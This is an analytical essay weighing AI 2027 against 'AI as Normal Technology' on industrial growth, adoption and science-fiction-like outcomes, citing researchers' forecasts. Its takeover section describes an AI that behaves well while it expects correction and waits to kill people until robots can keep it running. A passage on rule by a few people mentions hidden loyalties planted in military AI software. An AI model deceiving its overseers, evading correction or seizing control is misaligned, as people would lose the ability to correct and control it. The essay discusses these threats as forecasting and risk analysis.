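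### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. AI designs the robots at superhuman speed, so the main delays come from buying, assembling and moving equipment. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and spread over large parts of the ocean.

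The zones are a plausible way around permits and planning rules, but they would not speed up the physical work of construction. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Past surges in demand, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar surge now would double production of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months.

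That pace would fit the early part of the story, but the later part needs a faster one. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, so by 2030 the world would not yet have twice today's power supply. Binder assumes no new technology, while the AI in the story invents a lot of it. The story's dates therefore depend on superintelligence finding much faster ways to build power stations and factories within months, and getting them to work at full scale almost immediately.

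### Energy, materials and chips

Industry on Earth has room to grow much larger. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on 2% of the oceans would provide 100 times present energy use, an increase of between six and seven doublings. With today's designs, this would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining and substitute materials to close the gap, as they have in past shortages. Heat is a firmer limit. If fusion plants produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees.

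These limits are distant, but energy constraints would slow growth long before they stopped it. Binder finds that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If electricity came from solar power and batteries, the doubling time, before accounting for construction delays, would rise from about 0.9 years to 1.5. Metals matter less because mining them is such a small part of the economy that even large cost increases barely affect the total.

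Advanced chips are a more immediate worry. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that extra spending might not double semiconductor production every year, because the process is so complex and the equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not studied them in detail and acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. The objection is serious because input-output tables measure an industry's needs in money, and a machine that only one company can make may cost little relative to the whole economy and still slow its growth.

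### The weakest link

Economists have a general version of this worry. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on board worked. The economist Charles Jones calls such parts "weak links". In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

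Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the economy around this idea. In a simple case with two tasks, it works like this:

output = 1 / (1/x + 1/y)

If x and y are both 2, output is 1. If a machine makes x infinite and y stays at 2, output rises only to 2. Any further increase has to come from y. Jones and Tonetti find support for this in American history. They estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but automated no more tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth.

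In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that the large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

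The model's dates are less certain than its argument. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from an earlier version of the model, in which a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation happens too late even in Jones's fastest scenario, where growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30%. Jones and Tonetti also do not start by assuming superintelligence. Someone who does could accept their whole model and still expect an explosion soon after 2030, if superintelligence quickly automated the remaining tasks.

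In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder calculates that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because the people machines replaced could all move to the twentieth task. This assumes that the remaining task is spread evenly through the economy, that it needs no rare skills and people can learn it, and that more workers can speed it up.

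Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti measure income, while Binder counts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. When farming became far more productive, food became cheap, and American agriculture now accounts for less than 1% of GDP. Robots could have the same effect on manufactured goods. Factory output could double every year or two while GDP grew much more slowly, because people would spend most of their income on whatever was still scarce. Physical output is the better measure for questions about military power or the number of houses.

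Physical work could be the bottleneck if controlling a robot takes far more computing than reasoning does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work. Its figure for physical work is about 280 times what Binder assumes for any kind of work. On Binder's figures, one $425,000 server can replace more than a hundred workers. With the higher requirement, it would do less than half of one person's job, and automating manual work would make little financial sense until computing became much cheaper. Binder's figure comes from an estimate of what the human brain does, which includes controlling a body as well as thinking. The higher requirement is therefore more likely to reflect inefficient early methods than a permanent limit, but it could still delay the robots by years.

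The weak-link formula also changes the century-in-a-decade calculation, because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of equipment. Suppose instead that thinking and physical resources combine as x and y do above, that thinking accounts for 70% of research at the start, and that superintelligence then makes thinking unlimited. If the other numbers from their paper stay the same, progress over the decade depends on how fast laboratories and equipment multiply.

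| Growth of laboratories and equipment | Progress in ten years, at the usual rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 18 years |
| Doubling every two years | about 50 years |
| Doubling every year | about 110 years |

The figures would be higher if better simulation replaced many experiments, and lower if too much research had to wait for slow trials. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires laboratories to double about once a year from the start. That is slightly faster than Binder's estimate for an automated economy that reinvests everything it makes, and such an economy would first need several years to build up.

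## Would businesses, laws and habits slow the change?

Estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply assume that companies and governments would use AI as soon as they had it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who began writing about AI together at Princeton University, expect adoption to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their view and has become the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, which came out two weeks earlier.

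"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. It accepts that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but rejects the idea that AI would transform society as quickly as it improves.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages that run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which can require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models came first, then AI code editors, then individuals who used the editors to make simple apps. In the last stage, people would routinely have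 software that fits them personally.

Even after a breakthrough in methods, the later obstacles remain. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Much of a company's knowledge is also in its employees' heads, so an AI may have to learn each workplace separately. Other changes need many organisations to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

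They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in every hour of everyone's work would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 25%. A larger gain would require better AI or a different way of organising work.

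### The electric factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around the production line. Owners had to work out by trial and error how to arrange the machines and manage the work, and they needed workers with different training and more freedom to make decisions.

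Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to go through something similar with AI. The comparison fits a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else. It fits less well if AI becomes as capable as the best managers and engineers, because AI could then help redesign the company, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the start because it would have no old layout to replace. Its managers would still have to find out what works with real suppliers and customers, and faster thinking would shorten only part of that work.

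### Would people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can delegate a lot of work to AI without handing over power. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI, except in tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess. When a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep people in charge of the overall system.

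Narayanan and Kapoor picture a world with advanced AI in which more and more human work consists of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it. People would use control methods that already exist in other fields instead of approving every action, which would either waste the benefits of automation or lead reviewers to approve actions without checking them. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage such controls, because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

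### The reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, July 2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire specialists and train its doctors, but a doctor today can ask ChatGPT about a patient without consulting anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that AI spread this quickly because it resembles a human assistant, which makes it easy to fit into almost any job.

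The two sides disagree even about what has already happened. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that surveys of doctors count harmless uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In the survey they prefer, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a doctor can try ChatGPT on a few cases without changing how they treat most patients.

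The guide reports that nearly a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that habits change slowly. But OpenAI then made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically, which shows that a developer can sometimes remove such a barrier by redesigning the product.

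The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access would help control AI while it is close to human ability, but doubts that they would work on AI far beyond that level. Similarly, a company can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords, but it would need quite different precautions against a determined national intelligence agency.

### Does it matter if most people are slow?

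The AI Futures Project accepts that many organisations will resist AI for as long as they can, and that factories will take longer to change than offices. Its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the armed forces adopting AI early. If their adoption is enough to change the world, the habits of the average firm matter much less.

AI-run firms could have a similar effect in business. Suppose they start with 1% of an industry's output and double their output every year, while their competitors neither grow nor shrink. After three years they have only about 7% of the market, and a survey would find that nearly every firm works as it did before. They pass half in the seventh year. If they double every three years instead, they take about 20 years to reach half. The speed of the change therefore depends on how fast the early adopters can grow, which a survey of average firms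 does not measure.

Their growth would depend on whether customers trusted them and whether regulators let them expand. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good counterexample from self-driving cars, where the cautious company, Waymo, did best. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The technology took more than two decades to develop. Cotra and Narayanan discuss part of the reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for data from real roads, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. But Waymo was still an early adopter compared with the rest of the taxi business. The case shows that recklessness can be a poor strategy, but it is weaker evidence about whether firms that refuse to automate will survive.

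The largest gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is military AI, which they leave out because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project objects that military competition is central to the idea of an arms race, and that governments may avoid restraining civilian AI companies because their armed forces depend on those companies. It cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in mid-2025 as evidence that armies will adopt AI quickly. The contracts are weak evidence of speed, since an army can buy software years before it changes how it fights. Still, an army that fears losing a war has a much stronger reason to adopt AI quickly than a hospital does.

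For civilian government, the reply cites reports that officials may have used a chatbot to work out the Trump administration's tariffs in April 2025. The government denied doing so. If the reports are true, AI influenced a major decision without being formally adopted. But a person still chose to follow the advice, so this would be careless use of AI rather than AI taking over.

The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligence to remove obstacles itself, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This does not fully answer the point, because a government might willingly waive planning rules if it believed its rival was about to build a robot economy.

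### How the position has developed

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improves itself would not overcome the external obstacles to using it, because a better technical design does not change institutions. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement, in which it builds its own successors. Some readers had become more sympathetic to them after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those readers may have misunderstood them, since they predict gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

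That November the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* side wrote that it expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Both sides can therefore expect a gradual start, so evidence of a gradual start does not favour either view.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat programming, a profession with few regulatory barriers, as a test case. They describe the job as a sandwich, with deciding what to build at the top, writing it in the middle, and delivering it to users at the bottom. AI has compressed the middle, but they say that more capable AI alone will not automate the other two layers. They conclude that most other professions are probably even better protected (quoted in Willison 2026).

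In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that many companies had come close to having AI write all their code. He said they were releasing software moderately faster but still needed engineers, and that it was unclear whether users were better off. He was commenting on a chart in which Anthropic sorted its work by level of automation, with 0% still at the highest level. He predicts that even if AI can do every task someone can specify, people will do the essential but hard-to-define work between the tasks.

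This precedent is good evidence that automating coding doesn't immediately make programmers unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can also decide what to build. In the TasteVal experiments, the best model already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, although people had set the problems. AI did much worse in Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests, which left more for it to decide. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

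Their position on self-improvement has become more conditional. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework as correct unless and until there is a discontinuity. He gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, but explained why it did not worry him much. In the September note he still expected external obstacles to prevent an explosion, but wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, could break human control. He thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power. His view on this point is now quite close to the AI Futures Project's.

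Kapoor and colleagues have also founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They now start their analysis from the obstacles. If clinical trials would delay an AI-designed drug, for instance, they want to know whether trials could safely be faster. But if institutions can be reformed, the obstacles are less permanent than the comparison with electricity suggests.

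### Use of AI in late 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that 2027 would look much like 2025. So far, statistics on ordinary work in the United States are consistent with that. In the table, the Census Bureau's figures on business use of AI and Goldman Sachs's estimates for jobs come from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The other figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) and the economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

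| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25% overall, above 60% in computing and publishing |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, with no recent growth |
| Furman | Effect of data-centre construction on US GDP | About 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it |
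| Goldman Sachs | US layoffs that companies attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |

Fewer than a third of the employees who use AI do so every day. Furman's estimate mostly reflects building data centres, not work that AI has done, and he calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The layoffs come to about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million workers. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but a count of layoffs also misses jobs they never advertised. Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. HRD America's report on the November jobs figures puts unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled.

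Adoption has gone much further inside AI companies. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). These companies know the technology better than anyone, face little regulation of how they use it internally, and can try a new model before they sell it. The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to happen in this setting, and its early part would not show up in any of the national statistics. A few thousand researchers could double their pace without visibly affecting GDP.

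A more basic limitation is that the statistics describe AI that still needs people to give it work, check the results and deal with everyone else involved. If a firm can use AI only by retraining its staff and reorganising their work, adoption should be slow, as it was with electricity. But an AI that could do an entire job might require no more reorganisation than a new employee does. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related criticism that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's surveys have the same limitation as the statistics, because doctors who readily consult a chatbot might still refuse to let one treat patients alone.

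### What would distinguish the two views

The most direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be a competitive firm that AI ran without human staff. For example, a bookkeeping company that took customers from staffed rivals for several years, with people involved only as owners, would show that AI can handle the deciding and the delivering as well as the work in between. If AI could do every bookkeeping task but such firms kept failing because clients wanted a person to hold responsible, that would support the sandwich.

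Existing firms could provide similar evidence by producing much more without hiring. Software is a good place to look, since AI already writes most of the code at many companies. The measure of output would have to be something customers value, such as insurance claims settled correctly or working products delivered. Revenue would be a poor measure because it could fall as AI made products cheaper.

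How regulators treat capable systems would test the other side. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Medicine may soon provide a larger example. Microsoft's diagnostic system did much better than generalist doctors on simulated patients. If it did equally well in trials with real patients, and most countries still barred it from working on its own ten years later, that would show that institutions can greatly slow change. The AI Futures Project would expect some government to allow it much earlier, and others to follow when they saw the results.

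## Which science-fiction-like outcomes would become likely?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence to be built and used discuss a machine-run economy, a takeover by AI, rule by a few people through AI, new weapons of mass destruction, conscious computers, much longer lives and the settlement of space. Novels and films depicted all seven first, and many people reject the forecasters' whole argument for that reason.

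### The objection that it sounds like science fiction

*Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the absurdity heuristic: people often judge how likely something is by how well it fits what they already know. This usually works, since eggs don't unscramble themselves and most dropped objects fall. Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it misleads: when a known law of nature overrides appearances, as when a physicist can calculate that a helium balloon will rise; when good indirect evidence supports a result that seems wrong; and when the familiar pattern doesn't last, which is normal over fifty years. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years.

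Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by answering "I don't know" than by dismissing whatever seemed absurd. One reader fairly objected that he had looked only at absurd ideas that came true. Strangeness is a reason for some doubt, but treating a strange idea as practically impossible is a much stronger claim, and a serious mistake if the idea comes true. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. Someone who gave each a 1% chance would have been right nine times, but someone who gave each a 10% chance would have assigned about four times as much probability to the full set of outcomes.

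It is more useful to ask whether an outcome would break a known law of physics. Yudkowsky knows of no twentieth-century surprise that violated the conservation of energy. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opens his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with an example from 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the risk, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds, so we can use physics to rule out some outcomes but not to estimate the odds of the rest.

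The opposite mistake is to expect something because a story made it vivid. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that a novelist cannot write that the hero is 30% likely to be holding a titanium sword and 20% likely to be holding a crowbar. The writer has to pick one, and picks what suits the story. People who start from *The Matrix* argue about whether machines will keep humans in capsules, although nobody has given a reason to single out that possibility from millions of others. Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. When someone cited a Vernor Vinge character in a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

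*AI 2027* has some of the same problem, even though its writers published numerical forecasts alongside the story. Lifland told AXRP that the detailed forecasts of dates and takeoff came late, and that the team changed little because moving events by a year or two would have required so much rewriting. Yudkowsky's warning also applies to people who dismiss an AI takeover because it happened in *The Terminator*, since the film isn't evidence for or against one.

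### Is there a normal view of the long-run future?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answers the objection differently, arguing that the alternatives are strange too. He thinks AI could set off an explosion of productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could spread through the galaxy. A "conservative" who expects this to happen in 500 years, or even 100,000, still believes that people alive today are among the first intelligent beings in a galaxy that will later be full of them. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the dates in the two views would be less than a pixel apart. A "skeptic" who thinks it will never happen has to be confident that the technology is impossible, that humanity will die out first, or that everyone who could do it will choose not to.

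Expecting growth to continue as usual is no safer. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would end up about 10^86 times its present size, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth at that rate therefore has to end. If it ends soon, the last few centuries were a brief exception between two long periods of near stagnation, which is also a strange thing to believe about one's own time. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky points out that people are used to constant growth, but that growth accelerated through much of history.

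This is a good answer to anyone who rejects superintelligence only because it would make the present an unusual time. But it gives no reason to expect anything in particular by 2030 or 2100. Even a delay too short to see on a timeline of the galaxy, such as 500 years, would outlast everyone now alive and their great-grandchildren.

### Who benefits from the story?

Cegłowski lists six premises behind Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, from the existence of thinking minds to an AI that wants to redesign itself. He finds the early premises easy to accept, but compares belief in the Singularity to a religion. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) objects that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it, and he calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He thinks the warnings help them attract investment, avoid regulation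 and keep decisions in a few hands, while governments neglect people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

Both criticisms are good reasons to discount what AI executives say about superintelligence. They apply much less to evidence that outsiders can check, such as how many famous mathematics problems AI has solved or how long it takes to build a factory. A person can also accept O'Sullivan's account of who benefits and draw the opposite conclusion about regulation, since companies that profit from a dangerous technology need more supervision.

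An outcome's resemblance to science fiction mostly shows that somebody has imagined it before. Novelists imagined both moon landings and time machines, so the resemblance is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is. It is a reason to be wary of a forecast's details, because a forecaster who has read many robot novels may fill gaps with what they remember from them. Fiction could also make an outcome slightly more likely, if engineers set out to build what they enjoyed reading about.

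### Where the outcomes and probabilities come from

The fullest list of outcomes is MacAskill and Moorhouse's set of "grand challenges". They define a grand challenge as a development where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible civilisation. They wrote the list to oppose an "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either loses control of AI or uses it to solve every other problem.

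Some of the challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe are less dramatic. Competition could reward whichever country takes the most risks. Regimes could use AI to make their values permanent. AI could also change how people form beliefs, for better or worse. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. They also include "unknown unknowns", which they suspect may make up most of the challenges ahead.

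Many of the published probabilities come from a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" with excellent records, and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers for different speeds of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the "slow" one it is only a capable assistant.

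The panel has sometimes underestimated how soon things would happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first round, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4 percentage points a year. Levent Alpöge solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's internal models in November 2026. Forecasts that already assume rapid progress should be less prone to this error, because the experts do not have to guess the speed.

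### A machine-run economy

Machines could run the economy only if AI did nearly all the thinking that businesses need and robots did the physical work, including building more robots. Human-level AI might be enough, without superintelligence. Physical limits on energy and heat would allow far more output than today's. But a shortage of chips, a few jobs that machines cannot do, or voters who want to keep their jobs could prevent this outcome.

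Forecasts of economic growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, with growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, and one from Goldman Sachs, in which AI adds a total of 7% to world GDP over ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey in June and July 2026, gives forecasts between these two. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Those economies would double in about 14 years at 5%, and in about seven at 10%.

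These answers are surprising given the scenario, in which AI can do physical work as well as the best humans by 2030. Either the experts expect the remaining obstacles to hold back growth for twenty years, or they did not take the premise literally. GDP could also understate the change, since factory output may grow much faster than GDP.

### Takeover by AI

An AI could take over only if its goals conflicted with people's and it was capable enough to get its way. Today developers train AI partly by spotting bad behaviour and penalising it, which stops working when the AI does things its supervisors cannot understand. An AI that expected correction would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. In *AI 2027*, as Lifland explained to AXRP, the AI waits to kill people until its robots could almost certainly keep it running without them. By then people may still officially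 approve decisions, but they have little real power. A takeover of this kind depends on the industrial explosion as well as on superintelligence.

People could also lose control to AI gradually, without deception. Companies and governments would hand over one decision after another because their competitors do, and eventually people could not take the decisions back.

No known physical law rules out an AI takeover. Reliable methods for giving AI the right goals would prevent one, as would controls that worked on systems smarter than their operators, or a decision not to build such systems. Nobody has yet shown that these methods or controls are possible for superintelligence, or that a decision not to build it would last.

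Published estimates come from several kinds of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly, in a worried group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known individuals.

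| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment (no deadline) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Worried specialists, 2024 report | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters, 2024 report | The same | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
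| Yoshua Bengio, collected 2025 | "Doom", loosely defined | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected 2025 | The same | Over 95% |

The two groups' estimates in the 2024 report differ by a factor of more than 160, so an average would not be informative. The definitions also cover different outcomes. People could permanently lose power without dying, and a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without any AI taking over.

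Survey results also depend a great deal on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience nearly the same question as the 2023 survey, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had improved a lot since the 2023 survey. AI researchers are a selected group too, since people who think their field is likely to destroy humanity have a reason to leave it.

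### Rule by a few people

A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check, because a ruler with automated forces and an automated civil service would need far fewer supporters. Someone could also use a hidden instruction in the software to seize these forces from their lawful commanders, and a company with enough robots might build its own army.

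A president or chief executive could use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, because the AI would start with that person's power, while an AI acting alone would have to acquire power first. This would require reliable military AI but no new physics. A country could guard against it by requiring several institutions to approve the use of automated forces, and by having outsiders inspect the software for secret loyalties. Competition between companies with equally good AI would also help.

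That competition might not last if growth accelerates. If two economies both double every year and one is a year ahead, the leader stays twice as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which growth keeps speeding up, with size proportional to e^(t²). With a head start of one unit of time, the leader is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival reaches t = 1, and about 150 times as large at t = 2. This is a toy formula with extreme growth, but any growth that speeds up has some of this effect. Such a regime could also last a very long time. It could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its staff with fresh copies, so it would not have to worry about the next generation's opinions.

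The closest published forecast to one about rule by a handful of people through AI concerns ordinary authoritarian government. China and Russia, two of the world's ten largest economies, now count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. This is a poor guide to the chance of rule by a handful of people, because most authoritarian governments are much less extreme and because a seizure of power in the United States alone would not meet the forecast's threshold of two countries.

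### New weapons of mass destruction

In the 1980s, the world's explosives had about ten thousand times the destructive power they had in 1925. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that another century of progress, packed into a decade, would bring comparable surprises. Engineered diseases could spread faster than natural ones and kill a larger share of the people they infect. Developing them would require progress in biology but not a robot economy. Existing science is enough to build much larger nuclear arsenals, but production on that scale would require an industrial explosion.

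Their most memorable example is a swarm of drones the size of large beetles, one for every person on Earth, which they say would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They mistakenly halve the volume of each drone, but at the correct volume, about eight billion drones would still roughly fill the hangar. Insects show that flight is possible at this size. Storing the drones would be easier than making them work, since each could carry little energy and would have to find its target.

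Most of these weapons are clearly physically possible, since dangerous germs and nuclear bombs already exist. Better defences could prevent the worst results. Defences against disease include germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stocks of protective equipment, and systems that detect new infections early. But defences can also be destabilising. If a country were about to complete a perfect missile shield, a rival might be tempted to attack before the shield was finished.

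None of the forecasts above gives separate odds for weapons and takeover. The panel's 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress covers any AI-related cause that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people). The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%. They think a much smaller disaster is far more likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The causes they mention most are cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

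### Digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Creating one might not require any of the later steps in the argument, because a company could do it by accident with an AI no smarter than a person. Physics does not settle whether digital minds are possible. Brains obey physical laws and have experiences, but nobody knows whether a computer that processed information in the same way would have them too.

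Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025. The median expert thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle, and gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If the first arrived by 2040 and was a product of machine learning, the median expert expected that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. But in a larger survey they cite, AI researchers and the American public also gave a 50% chance by 2050, so the bias may not have affected that date much.

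Society could face moral claims on behalf of digital minds even if no such minds ever exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build AI companions that act as if they have feelings, because customers want them, and also to train AI to deny having feelings, because that avoids awkward questions. In either case, an AI's statements would not be good evidence of whether it has feelings. If countries gave digital minds political rights, a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would let whichever AI copied itself fastest decide elections.

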